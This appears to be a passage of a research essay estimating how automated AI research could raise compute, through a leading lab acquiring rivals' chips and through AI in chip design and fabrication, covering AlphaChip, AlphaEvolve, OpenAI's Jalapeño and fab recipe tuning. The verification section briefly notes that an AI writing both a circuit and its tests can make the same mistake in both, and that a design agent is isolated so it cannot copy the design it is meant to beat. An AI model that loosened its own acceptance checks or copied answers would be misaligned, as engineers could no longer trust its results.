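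A leader also doesn't need all its chips in one place. Dylan Patel estimates that the main training run for Anthropic's Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when the company had several gigawatts. He estimates that a typical lab uses 50% of its compute for research, 10% for developing the final model and 40% for serving customers. Scattered data centres can handle most of the research and nearly all the work for customers.

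### Would a rival sell?

A trailing developer that understood what the leader had achieved might refuse any ordinary offer. Suppose it has 5 gigawatts of compute and thinks it has a 10% chance of catching up, which would be worth $2 trillion. That chance is worth $200 billion, or $40 million per megawatt, on top of what the chips earn today. If the chance falls to 1%, it is worth only $4 million per megawatt. The rival becomes willing to sell as it loses hope, but by then the leader may have got most of what it wanted from the burst of automated research.

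Developers seem to think this way. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. A company that believes this has the strongest reason to keep its research compute when a competitor automates research first.

A rival may not know why the leader wants its compute. A leader that keeps its best model inside the company can bid for chips as though it needed them to serve many customers, which is how Anthropic's rental from SpaceX looked. A very high bid would make other companies suspicious, so secrecy works best for modest purchases.

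Even a rival that expects the leader to become enormously valuable might give up compute in return for shares, because it would then benefit from the leader's success. Amazon and Google already come close to this arrangement. Both develop AI models that compete with Claude, supply Anthropic with compute, and have invested in it. Amazon has put in $13 billion since 2023, according to Mint, though its stake may not exceed 12%. But a trailing developer run by people who want to build advanced AI themselves, or who distrust the leader, may not consider money a fair exchange for compute.

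Selling compute would also set a developer back less if it could keep up with fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute try to compete. They copy published methods, hire researchers, and train their models on the outputs of better ones (distillation). The essay tentatively concludes that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold compute gap, perhaps a factor of several. A developer that sold half of its compute might therefore roughly keep its position in the race, as long as the leader kept releasing new models to distil.

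### Several leaders at once

So far we have assumed a single leader. Second Thoughts judged the race between OpenAI and Anthropic too close to call in the second quarter of 2026, and each has gained on the other since. Two companies that can use a chip equally well will bid against each other for it.

Suppose the leader would earn $100 million a year from a megawatt of compute and the next-best bidder would earn $30 million. The leader needs to offer only slightly more than $30 million and keeps nearly $70 million. If a second leader would earn $95 million, the price can rise to about $95 million, and the winner keeps about $5 million. The trailing developer still loses the chips, but the chips' owner gets almost all the benefit and the leaders have little left to buy more.

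The two would probably also split the chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic had divided the compute of the other three developers equally at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have gained the equivalent of about seven months of compute growth at the trend rate, and Anthropic about nine. A company could approach the full gain only if it were clearly ahead of all the others while it was buying, and if its rivals did not automate their own research a few months later.

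### One developer's gain and the field's

As a group, the five developers in the table could gain compute only by taking chips used elsewhere, such as by advertising systems or smaller companies. They already used 38–51% of the world's compute, so taking all the rest would multiply their joint supply by 2 to 2.6, equal to seven to eleven months of growth at the trend rate. A leader that used all the extra chips to serve more customers would speed up research only through the added revenue.

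Moving compute from trailing labs to the leader speeds up overall AI progress more if labs learn little from one another. If they learned nothing, chips at trailing labs would contribute nothing to the world's best model. But it would matter little which lab ran an experiment if every lab immediately learned what the others discovered, and moving chips to the leader would then help only because the leader used them better.

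Today's labs are somewhere in between. Epoch AI notes that several of them built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. The leaders also learn from smaller labs, especially those that publish their models. If a transfer of compute closed one of these smaller labs, the leader would lose some of the ideas it gets from them.

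During a burst of automated research, rivals might copy discoveries too slowly for it to matter. If progress were five times faster than usual, a rival that took seven months to reproduce a discovery would by then be behind by almost three years of progress at the ordinary pace. The leader would seldom learn anything new from the rival's experiments, so nearly all the compute the rival gave up would be a gain for the most advanced models.

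## What AI can do in chip design

Designing better chips requires no new fab and, unlike taking over a rival's chips, adds to the world's compute. Design is also the part of the chip industry most like AI research, because engineers do nearly all of it on computers and much of what they produce is code.

AI could speed up chip design or make the chips themselves better. One gain doesn't always bring the other, and a design finished early still has to wait for the fab to make it.

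### From idea to working chip

Architects first decide what the chip should be good at and how to divide its area among arithmetic units, memory and the connections between them. Engineers then describe each part in a hardware description language such as Verilog. This description, called RTL (register-transfer level), specifies how data moves through the chip on each clock tick. Verification engineers look for mistakes by simulating the RTL and proving that certain errors cannot occur.

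Software translates the RTL into logic gates. Physical designers then arrange the gates and wires so that every signal arrives on time and the chip stays within its power limit. After a last round of checks, called sign-off, the company sends the finished layout to the fab, a step called tape-out. Any later change to the circuits means making more wafers. When the first chips come back, engineers run real software on them, fix what they can and test whether the chips will last before volume production begins.

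| Stage | Rough time for an AI accelerator | Pure computer work? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3–9 months | Yes |
| Writing the RTL | 6–12 months | Yes |
| Verification | 9–18 months, mostly alongside the RTL and layout | Yes |
| Physical layout | 6–12 months, overlapping with the RTL | Yes |
| Sign-off and tape-out | A few weeks | Yes |
| Making the first chips | 4–6 months | No |
| Testing and qualification | 6–12 months | Partly |
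| First volume production | 4–6 months | No |

Most of these ranges are rough judgements, and projects vary a lot. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, puts the traditional design cycle at 18 months to two years (Tom's Hardware, *‘This is how AI should be used’*). *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), a perspective paper on AI in hardware design, cites a 2021 industry estimate that advanced wafers take 14–20 weeks to make.

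### AlphaChip and its critics

The best-known early use of AI in chip design was for layout. A chip contains large blocks, mostly memory, and their positions affect the length of the wires between them. Shorter wires generally make a chip faster and reduce its power use. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described an AI method for placing these blocks. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

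A neural network places one block at a time. Once it has placed them all, ordinary software arranges the small logic cells around them, and the network gets a score based on wire length and crowding. Over many attempts, it learns which placements score well, a process called reinforcement learning. Practice on earlier blocks helps it with new ones.

Google compared AlphaChip's layouts with those of its own engineers and an academic placement program, and judged them as good or better on the main measures. AlphaChip took under six hours, while the engineers needed months. Google has since used the method in several generations of its TPUs. In 2024 it said that AlphaChip had laid out 25 blocks of its Trillium TPU, with wires about 6% shorter on average than in its engineers' versions.

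Other researchers doubted that the method was better than existing tools. In 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt it and ran it on public test designs. A commercial tool generally did better, and so did simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes and mostly keeps the improvements. Igor Markov of the design-tool company Synopsys argued in 2024 that the *Nature* paper had left out important details, including AlphaChip's use of starting positions from a commercial tool.

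Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had skipped the practice on earlier blocks, used far less computing power and stopped training too soon. *Nature* kept the paper and published an addendum. Outsiders cannot repeat the original comparison because Google's TPU designs are secret. AlphaChip's layouts are good enough to manufacture, but nobody has shown publicly that they beat what the best conventional tools would have produced for the same chips.

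Chen, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation*, say that reinforcement learning has had some success in placement. They also say that, more generally, AI models for layout often fail on designs unlike those they were trained on. The workshop took place in December 2024, before language models had done much in this field.

### AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU circuit

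In 2025, Google DeepMind applied language models to the code that describes a chip's circuits, rather than to the chip's layout. In its AlphaEvolve system, Gemini models propose changes to a program, and the system scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. DeepMind gave it the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit, which engineers had already optimised heavily. The task was to reduce the circuit's area and power use without changing what it did.

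AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a chip design. TPU engineers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google included it in a forthcoming TPU. DeepMind published no figure for the saving and acknowledged that software used later in the design process had independently caught the same redundancy. The change improved the source code but probably made little difference to the finished chip.

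### OpenAI's Jalapeño

The strongest evidence comes from Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which it designed for inference. OpenAI and Broadcom (2026) announced in June that they had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, possibly the fastest cycle ever for an advanced chip of this kind.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First RTL | Tape-out, November 2025 | 9 months |
| First hiring, mid-2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | About 16 months |
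| Initial architecture, late 2024 | First chips, May 2026 | Under 20 months |
| First hiring, mid-2024 | Planned deployment, end of 2026 | About 30 months |

ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live account of a conference talk, gives the start of the nine-month count. Shan, Xie and Nanos's *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026) gives the 16-month figure. Peddie's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño* gives the tape-out date, and Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports the return of the first chips.

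Nine months is 2 to 2.7 times as fast as the 18 months to two years that Ho gives as traditional for this stage. The project as a whole sped up less. It took about 30 months and would have taken 39–45 if this stage had lasted the traditional time, so OpenAI saved roughly a quarter to a third of the total time.

AI doesn't explain all of this. Ho told Tom's Hardware that the team had avoided difficult options such as stacking chips. It also had very good engineers and Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon. Nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison. Ho would not promise that the next one would take nine months, only that AI would speed up the work.

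AI helped most where the work looked like ordinary programming. The team, which averaged fewer than 100 people, described parts of the chip in XLS, Google's open-source tool for converting software-like code into Verilog. Models could analyse, modify or write this code, and engineers then checked the results. According to Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años*, AI contributed much less to the physical design, which still depended on Broadcom and human engineers. OpenAI used the standard commercial tools for sign-off because Ho sees no real alternative today.

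The models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI began the project with o3-mini in early 2025. The precursors of GPT-6 Astra that it used late in the project could work directly in Verilog and were close to running some design tools on their own. The nine months therefore mainly reflect what 2025's models could do.

OpenAI also found that its models reduced the area of the matrix unit by 10% and the logic in the vector unit by about 13%, compared with human-optimised versions. Both units work in the finished chip. OpenAI then tried the approach on parts of AMD's graphics chips and reported gains of up to 14% in power, performance and area. AMD has sent some of those circuits for manufacturing.

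### Design agents in 2026

Some newer systems let AI agents run a whole sequence of design tools. *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source one from the University of California, Berkeley. In the paper's simplest example, an engineer supplies a specification and a set of tests, and an agent designs hardware to match. The system simulates the design on several machines at once, checks the results and sends the agent feedback until the design is fast enough. The agent works in an isolated environment so that it can't copy the existing design it is meant to beat.

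In a harder trial, agents added features to BOOM, an open-source processor. The modified processor correctly ran more than 25 trillion instructions from a standard test suite. Cui and colleagues report that it was substantially faster than the original, within the area and clock frequency limits of real manufacturing processes. These results come from simulation and design tools rather than a working chip.

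AI may also be able to do the architects' work. Sankaralingam, an Nvidia researcher, estimates in the position paper *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) that a company seriously considers only 50–100 structurally different designs per generation. He proposes a system that would examine 10,000 candidates a week, discard most after quick reasoning, and simulate the few that remain. He thinks this could cut the architecture stage from more than ten months to a few weeks.

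To test the idea, Sankaralingam took the problems from 95 recent research papers, removed the solutions and had a language model try each one five times. Another model judged 471 of the 475 proposals viable (99%, although the paper gives 95%) and found that 232 matched the published solution. Models can evidently produce plausible ideas in large numbers, but nobody built these mechanisms, so it is unclear how many would work in a real chip.

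Benchmarks have also become more realistic. Wang traces a progression from VerilogEval, which compares generated code with a reference, to HWE-Bench, in which agents repair bugs in real hardware projects. CLOSER-Bench covers the work from specification to physical layout on a fixed budget. None of these benchmarks shows that an agent can maintain a design for years or deliver a working chip.

Companies that sell design software report the largest speed-ups. Cadence says its tools raise productivity up to tenfold in some design and verification tasks, and that one validation job fell from five weeks to less than a day. Synopsys reports that its tools reached validated RTL up to 50 times as fast in a demonstration. Wang warns against combining these figures because the companies chose different tasks, baselines and standards for accepting the result. None measures the time to deliver a whole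 chip.

### What faster design does to the whole cycle

Suppose a chip takes 36 months from first concept to volume production, and 18 of those months are design. If AI makes design five times as fast, the new total is:

18 / 5 + 18 = 21.6 months

The whole cycle is only 1.7 times as fast because 18 of the remaining 22 months come after tape-out. Even instant design would leave those 18 months. If design were 2 to 2.7 times as fast, as Jalapeño achieved, the whole cycle would take 25–27 months.

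Wang does a similar calculation with more stages. In his example, specification and RTL take 15% of a project, verification 35%, layout and integration 20%, fabrication 20% and testing the finished chip 10%. In his middle scenario, the RTL stage becomes four times as fast and verification twice as fast, with smaller gains elsewhere, which makes the whole project about 1.5 times as fast. In his most optimistic scenario, the project becomes twice as fast. The inputs are all hypothetical, but the calculation shows how strongly the stages that speed up least limit the overall gain.

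A shorter cycle may bring chips out earlier without making releases more frequent. A company with 36-month projects can already release a chip every year by starting a new project every year. If each project then takes 22 months, the company's chips arrive about 14 months earlier than they would have, but still once a year. If AI chips improve 1.4-fold a year, new chips at any given date will be about 1.5 times as good as they would otherwise have been. When compute is tripling annually, that equals about four and a half months of growth. The real gain would be smaller, because some of the improvement comes from new manufacturing processes and memory, which faster design does not bring forward.

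One reason Ho gives for not repeating nine-month cycles back to back is that the underlying technology would not have changed enough, and a chip that is 2% better isn't worth replacing a fleet for.

### Checking the design and waiting for the fab

Verification is also computer work, but it may speed up less than the rest of design. Suppose it takes up half of the 18 months of design, and AI makes it only twice as fast while everything else becomes five times as fast. Design then takes 6.3 months, of which verification takes 4.5.

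Designers verify so carefully because they can't patch a circuit after manufacture, as they could with software. Fixing a serious bug can require another set of wafers and several more months in the fab. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects got a fully successful first version, and 75% ran late. A design-tool vendor sponsored the survey, which relied on companies' own answers, but the low success rate suggests that better verification could help a lot.

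Wang gives an example of a small repair that introduces an error tests can miss. An engineer asks an AI assistant to speed up a buffer, a circuit that holds data on its way from one part of a chip to another. The assistant's version passes the usual tests. But if the next part of the chip suddenly stops accepting data, the new buffer may lose an item that it has already taken in but has no room to keep. A short test in which the next part is always ready would miss this. Changing the buffer can also move other circuits, so engineers may have to repeat timing checks across much of the chip.

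An AI system that writes both a circuit and its tests can make the same mistake in both. The long-standing practice is to keep the two jobs separate, but Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), chip designers and researchers from Meta, New York University and Stanford, say in *Academia x Industry* that they are seeing many cases where AI does both. They add that AI has far fewer chip designs than software programs to learn from, because companies keep their designs confidential.

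More capable models will probably also speed up verification, because they can write better tests, explain failures and construct proofs. A developer with plenty of compute can also run many simulations at once. Wang accepts this, but argues that the system proposing a change must not be able to loosen the standard for accepting it.

Better checking could save about as much time as faster design. If a second version of a chip adds six months, and AI halves the share of projects that need one from 86% to 43%, the average project would finish 2.6 months sooner. By comparison, making design instant rather than five times as fast would save 3.6 months in the 36-month example.

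Faster code doesn't speed up fabrication, because wafers have to pass through a long series of physical steps. OpenAI's Jalapeño took about six months from tape-out to the return of the first chips, and OpenAI would have had to wait that long even if design had been instantaneous. AI may improve the manufacturing steps too, but that requires work on machines and materials.

AI can more easily shorten the testing after the chips come back. In one test on Jalapeño, an important part of a language model initially ran at 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit. OpenAI's models raised this to 88.94% in about 40 hours by rewriting the software, according to Infobae, but they could not repair the circuits. OpenAI has since made a revised version of Jalapeño that does up to 25% more work per watt, so the nine-month design evidently left room for improvement.

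### Could design be a hundred times faster?

In *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design*, Li (2026) predicts that fully autonomous design will be tens to hundreds of times faster than design with people involved. Li, who works for the start-up Nova Silicon, offers no measurements to support this. Li argues that language models can apply knowledge of the physics and methods of circuit design to rule out bad options before simulating them, whereas older optimisation software searches without that knowledge.

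Speed-ups of this size are plausible for individual tasks, judging by AlphaChip's six hours or the vendors' demonstrations. A complete design would speed up this much only if every slow step did. A hundredfold speed-up would cut 18 months of design to five and a half days. Yet large designs can require weeks of going back and forth between routing, simulation and verification, and Li describes physical simulation as time-consuming. Agents can run more simulations in parallel, but they often need the result of one before they can set up the next.

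Even if Li is right, the effect on delivery is small. In the 36-month example, the total is 18.2 months if design is a hundred times as fast and 21.6 months if it is five times as fast. The extra speed would matter more if designers used it to try many more designs before choosing one.

### How much better the chips could be

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the Jalapeño chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 at peak throughput, and that it responds 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI ran three publicly available models on a benchmark from SemiAnalysis and compared the chips by their rated power.

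Only a small part of this advantage can come from the circuits that AI is known to have improved. Jalapeño also has newer memory, and OpenAI designed the entire system around inference. If the matrix and vector units take up half of the chip, making them 10–13% smaller leaves room for about 11–15% more of them. That would equal four to five months of the usual improvement in chips, or five to seven weeks of total compute growth at the threefold rate. This estimate assumes the extra units would be fully used, but when a model is generating an answer, memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic does.

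Larger gains would have to come from the architecture. Sankaralingam reports that automated systems have found designs two to three times better than human ones, though not in finished chips. Doubling the computing power from each wafer would equal about seven and a half months of compute growth once the new chips had replaced the old ones.

He also describes an opportunity that human chip architects missed for years. A language model first reads a prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes its answer, which mostly requires fast memory. Using different chips for the two phases could raise throughput 1.8 to 2.5 times, yet companies kept selling one chip for both. OpenAI considered separate chips but decided against them. According to ServeTheHome, the company argued that the balance between the phases keeps changing, so some of the specialised chips would often sit idle while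 still drawing power. Its Jalapeño chip instead handles both phases and switches off the parts it doesn't need. Which approach is better depends on what future models require, and searching through more designs may not be enough to find that out.

Jalapeño still needs high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's wafers, so a better design lets OpenAI get more from each wafer but doesn't avoid the shortage.

### Chips designed for older models

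Chen, Cong and colleagues observe in *AI+HW 2035* (2026) that AI changes within months while hardware takes years, so designers optimise future chips for current models. A burst of automated research would worsen this mismatch. If software progressed at five times its normal pace, it would make seven and a half years of ordinary progress in the 18 months between tape-out and volume production. A chip tailored closely to the models available when it was designed could then be poorly suited to the latest ones.

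Faster design reduces the problem because architects can wait longer before committing, which Sankaralingam regards as one of its main benefits. But making the design stage five times faster doesn't shorten the 18 months after tape-out.

Designers can also make a chip more flexible, though this usually makes it less efficient. Ho says in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* that Jalapeño is programmable and not tied to OpenAI's own models. His team had AI write much of the software and got three open-weight models, including one of OpenAI's, running well on the chip within two months, although the original production plan had not included them. AI-written versions of some important routines were 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as expert-written ones. Automated programmers could therefore keep an ageing chip useful for longer, and automated researchers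 could design new models to suit existing chips. But all three models are transformers, the type of model OpenAI designed Jalapeño for, so the chip has not yet run a very different type.

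## What AI can do in chip fabrication

After OpenAI sent the Jalapeño design to the fab, it waited about six months for the first chips. AI could shorten that wait somewhat. It could also help fabs make more or better chips with the machines they already have, which would probably matter more.

### How a wafer becomes chips

A fab builds a chip in layers. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film on the wafer and another coats the film with a light-sensitive material called resist. A lithography machine then projects the layer's pattern onto the resist from a plate called a mask. A chemical bath washes away part of the resist and leaves some of the film bare. Etching removes the bare film, often with a plasma, an electrically charged gas. Other machines measure the result before the wafer moves on.

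Some of these steps work almost atom by atom. In atomic layer deposition, a machine lets in one gas and clears it out, then does the same with a second. Each cycle adds roughly a tenth of a nanometre, so a 10-nanometre film takes about a hundred cycles.

Fabricating a chip takes hundreds of steps, nearly half of which use complex plasma processes, according to *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki et al., 2023). Nvidia (2026) counts thousands of steps at TSMC, perhaps because it counts smaller operations separately. An advanced wafer typically takes 14–20 weeks to process.

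Each step has a recipe, a set of values for things like pressure, temperature, electrical power and gas flow. A process node is a generation of such recipes, together with their machines and design rules. TSMC's 3-nanometre process is one example, though the number in the name no longer measures any part of the chip.

### More chips from the same fab

The Korea Times (2026) reports that SK hynix, a leading memory maker, wants to raise the productivity of its existing fabs because new ones take a long time to build. One way is to increase the yield, the share of chips that work.

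Suppose a chip goes through 500 steps and each step ruins one chip in a thousand. The yield would be 0.999 to the power 500, or about 61%. If AI halved the losses at every step, the yield would rise to 78%. A wafer with room for 60 large chips would then produce about 47 working ones instead of 36. Each month, a fab that processes 10,000 wafers would make roughly 103,000 more working chips without buying more machines.

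That is 28% more chips. If compute triples each year, the extra chips equal just under two months of growth after the first year, and 2.7 months once newer chips have replaced the older stock. Even a perfect yield would add only 65% more chips, or five and a half months of growth.

These yields are invented, because fabs keep the real ones secret. The true gain could well be smaller, because designers often build spare parts into large chips so that they can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest. Extra processors are also useless without extra memory. Yield is especially important for high-bandwidth memory, because one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. With 12 layers, 89% of stacks work if each layer has a 99% chance of working, but only 78% do if that chance is 98%.

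Process knowledge can also get more wafers out of each machine. If engineers could print a 3-nanometre wafer with 18 passes through an EUV machine instead of about 20, the same machines could handle 11% more wafers, which would be valuable while the machines are scarce. A new process node can fit more transistors on each wafer, but it takes years to develop and its early yields tend to be low.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) therefore expect AI research in the chip industry to increase both the number and quality of chips, even without new fabs.

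### Computing the masks

Light spreads out as it passes the edges of very small shapes, so a mask that simply copied the circuit would print rounded corners and misplaced edges on the wafer. Engineers therefore distort the mask so that the printed pattern comes out right, a technique called optical proximity correction. The calculations for a full set of masks for one chip can take 30 million or more hours of processor time, according to eeNews Europe. Thirty million hours is about a month of work for 40,000 processors.

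TSMC has moved some of this work to Nvidia's graphics chips, and the gains that companies report vary widely. In 2024, Nvidia said that joint tests had run one type of mask calculation 45 times as fast. In 2025, Samsung claimed a 20-fold gain in performance with the same Nvidia software. In June 2026, Nvidia said that TSMC was getting a 20–50% improvement in cost-effectiveness or cycle time. The 2026 figure is a comparison at equal total cost, which probably explains much of the difference, since a graphics chip costs far more than an ordinary processor.

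Most of that speedup in mask calculations comes from faster hardware rather than AI. Nvidia has also used generative AI to draft a nearly finished mask, which conventional physics software then completes. It says this doubles the speed again. But if the calculation takes a month, halving it saves only two weeks in a chip project that lasts years. Masks that print more accurately could be worth more than the time saved, because they would raise the share of chips that work.

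Language models may help make mask correction more accurate. The correction software follows a recipe that can include tens of thousands of lines of rules for particular shapes, and a rule that fixes one badly printed spot may spoil another. In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, revise such recipes for 20 small layouts. The model could test ten changes per layout in a commercial simulator, and it recorded each change's effects.

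| Method | Largest edge error, transistor-gate layer | Largest edge error, metal layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 nm | 22.1 nm |
| Bayesian optimisation | 17.9 nm | 21.8 nm |
| Same model, simpler set-up | 17.3 nm | 19.6 nm |
| Model with notes and process guidance | 5.4 nm | 15.7 nm |

The figures are averages over ten layouts for each layer. Bayesian optimisation is a standard search method that uses past results to choose the next test. In this experiment it could only adjust settings chosen in advance, whereas the model could write new rules. The layouts came from an open academic design kit for a 45-nanometre process, many generations behind the leading edge, and Li and colleagues did not print any wafers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model can learn from a few tests than that it could improve TSMC's masks.

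### Engineers against algorithms

Etching is harder to calculate than lithography. The plasma, wafer and machine interact in too many ways to model exactly, so engineers find recipes largely by trial and error. Kanarik and colleagues at the toolmaker Lam Research turned this task into a game to test whether algorithms could find recipes more cheaply.

Players had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. They could change 11 settings, and the hole had to meet six requirements at once, including ones for its depth and its width at several points. Players tested their recipes on a simulator instead of a real machine, so they all faced the same conditions. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000 and each batch of recipes another $1,000, based on real costs. A recipe chosen at random had a 0.003% chance of success.

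The best of three senior engineers met the target for $105,000. Three Bayesian optimisation algorithms with no prior knowledge of plasma then made 100 attempts each, and only 13 of the 300 attempts were cheaper than that engineer's. Lam let one of the failed attempts continue until it succeeded, which cost $739,000.

The engineers used their experience to get close to the target quickly, then struggled to meet all six requirements together. The algorithms wasted most of their tests on hopeless settings, but they were good at fine-tuning once they had a promising starting point. So Kanarik and colleagues gave the algorithms the expert's early results and a narrower range for each setting. With the best algorithm and the best handover point, the median cost fell to $52,000.

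The timing of the handover from the expert to the algorithms mattered a great deal. With the earliest handover, the algorithms had too little guidance, and most attempts cost more than the expert working alone. With a late one, the expert had already spent money on tests that no longer helped much. Kanarik and colleagues found the best moment by trying several, which a real fab could not afford to do for every recipe.

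### Recipe tuning since 2023

Lam said at the time that it was building these lessons into its development work, according to *AI for IC process technology development* (2023). Later methods try to give the computer the knowledge that Lam's algorithms lacked.

In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) first trained a neural network to imitate the etching machine. They trained a second network on this imitation before testing it on the "real" machine, which was also simulated. The second network then needed five rounds, compared with at least 20 for Lam's hybrid method and 84 for a senior engineer. The comparison favours the new method because it leaves out the data needed to train the imitation. Gu and colleagues also took the other two numbers from Lam's study instead of running all three methods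 on the same simulator.

A language model may need no such training, since its training data already includes much of what engineers have published. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, asked OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 to tune a simulated atomic layer deposition process by choosing how long to let in each of the two gases. The models reported success in nearly every run, after an average of 5 to 26 tests depending on the process and the starting point.

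The models sometimes stopped too early. On a slow process with a poor starting point, GPT-5's chosen settings gave only 86% of the full growth per cycle on average. Results also varied a lot from run to run. The task had just two settings to adjust, compared with 11 in Lam's game. But both models are more than a year old, and today's are much stronger.

Real experiments are rarer. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, an algorithm chose the settings for growing semiconductor films in a laboratory. Researchers extracted a general rule from its results, and a person who followed the rule almost matched the algorithm's best film after 58 runs. Engineers can therefore learn reusable rules from an algorithm's search, though growing one film in a laboratory is much simpler than carrying out the hundreds of steps in a fab.

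SK hynix has made the boldest claims. Financial News' *Semiconductor complexity is rising steeply* (2026) reports the company as saying that a joint project with Nvidia had cut the number of wafers needed for process work to a tenth, and that AI had cut the time to identify a new material to one four-hundredth. The company did not say which process or material it meant, or what it was comparing with. If the tenfold reduction in wafers held for process development in general, it would be larger than the gain from Lam's hybrid method.

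### Controlling yield and equipment

Once a recipe works, the fab has to get the same result on every wafer, even though machines drift and differ slightly from one another. Measuring every wafer after every step would take too long, so fabs measure a sample. AI can estimate the results for the other wafers from the machines' sensor readings, a method called virtual metrology. The fab can then correct its settings for each wafer instead of waiting for the next sample.

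SK hynix has used such a system, Panoptes VM, in mass production since December 2022. Asia Business Daily's *SK Starts Wafer Process AI 'PanoptesVM' Operation* reported at launch that it had cut process variation by 21.5% and improved yield, but gave no figure for the yield gain. TechPowerUp later reported a 29% reduction in variation, after virtual measurements on more than 50 million wafers. In 2026, SK hynix described newer uses of the same data, such as finding machines that perform differently from neighbouring ones and explaining why one layer is misaligned with the layer below.

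TSMC uses AI in similar ways. According to Nvidia, TSMC feeds hundreds of thousands of process measurements into machine-learning models, classifies tiny defects from images, and uses graphics chips to plan the order in which wafers go through the machines. Nvidia calls the reduction in variation significant and the productivity gains notable, but gives no figures for either.

A 29% reduction in variation would save only a few wafers if nearly all of them were already within the allowed range. Fabs have also used systems like Panoptes for years, so the benefits are already part of the trend.

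Chip-makers are now trying to give AI more control. TrendForce's *AI Agents Enter Chipmaking* relays Korean reports that SK hynix is testing AI agents on its later-stage production lines in Cheongju, South Korea, and aims to have autonomous fabs by 2030. Samsung reportedly requires suppliers to include AI agents in new equipment, and its memory division has reportedly cut the time needed to update process design kits by more than 95%. Chip designers use these kits to see what a process can make. Updating them is mostly computer work, which helps explain the large saving.

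### Waiting for wafers

Automated process engineers could think much faster than people, but they would still need to test many of their ideas on real wafers. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. A test costs $1,000 in Lam's game, and AI companies spend billions of dollars a quarter on compute. Engineers can measure the effect of an etch within the fab, but they may learn how it affects the finished chip only after all the remaining steps. If a wafer takes 14–20 weeks, a team that waits for each result before starting the next test gets about three tries a year.

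Engineers can avoid some of this delay by running only a few neighbouring steps, or by testing many versions at once. Parallel tests take wafers and machines away from production, but a large fab can spare some. TSMC makes at least 160,000 wafers a month on its 3-nanometre process, so it could use 1,600 of them for experiments and lose only 1% of its output. However, it is hard to choose 1,600 useful experiments before seeing any results.

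Simulation could help with that choice. Lam's simulator took less than ten minutes per recipe on 16 processor cores, so an AI company with about 16,000 cores could try a million recipes in a week. But the simulator matched real experiments only qualitatively, and chips need accuracy close to the size of an atom. Kanarik and colleagues expect that engineers will always need new data near the target, where small interactions between settings matter most. Real wafers and machines also vary in ways that Lam deliberately left out of its game.

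Better simulators would reduce the number of real tests needed. Nvidia says its software speeds up TSMC's chemistry simulations for new materials by a factor of 50 on average. Faster simulations let engineers include more detail, but speed alone doesn't make a simulation accurate. Automated researchers could also improve the simulation models and use each real test to correct them.

The engineers in Lam's game tried about four recipes per batch, while the algorithms tried one at a time, so an algorithm that needed half as many tests could still take twice as long. AI would save the most time if it could choose a whole batch of good experiments at once.

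### Secret data and unwritten skill

An AI developer can train its models on its own code and experiments, but it lacks similar access to chip-making data. TSMC and its competitors guard their recipes, and toolmakers and chemical suppliers hold other parts of the knowledge. In February, Lee Sung-hoon, who leads process research at SK hynix, said that no company could manage alone and called for the whole industry to work together on data and AI models, but companies that compete on yield have good reasons to refuse.

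Even within one company, much of the knowledge is hard to find. Li and colleagues describe how the reasons for past changes to mask recipes are scattered among engineers, code and logs. Davidson and colleagues note that specialists often pass their skills directly to apprentices, which is partly why they expect AI to automate chip research later than AI research. SK hynix hopes to capture its engineers' judgement in an "operational AI" that would help run its fabs, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030*.

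Ryan Greenblatt thinks AI could learn the missing skills on the job. In his August interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, he suggests training models on many different tasks in which they must work out an unfamiliar situation from limited feedback. Such a model could start at TSMC without having seen the company's data and learn as a new engineer does. Greenblatt says current models can understand a large, unfamiliar codebase in an hour about as well as a person does after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years.

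Patel doubts that this ability would carry over so far, because very clever people he knows aren't very effective in fields they don't understand. Lam's game gives a rough idea of the value of experience. The engineers all had doctorates in the physical sciences, but those with more than seven years of experience needed about half as much money as those with less than one to make the same progress. On that task, a model that learned only as much as a good beginner would need about twice as many tests as an expert, a handicap it might overcome. Experience may count for more in a real fab, where the problem could be in any of hundreds of steps.

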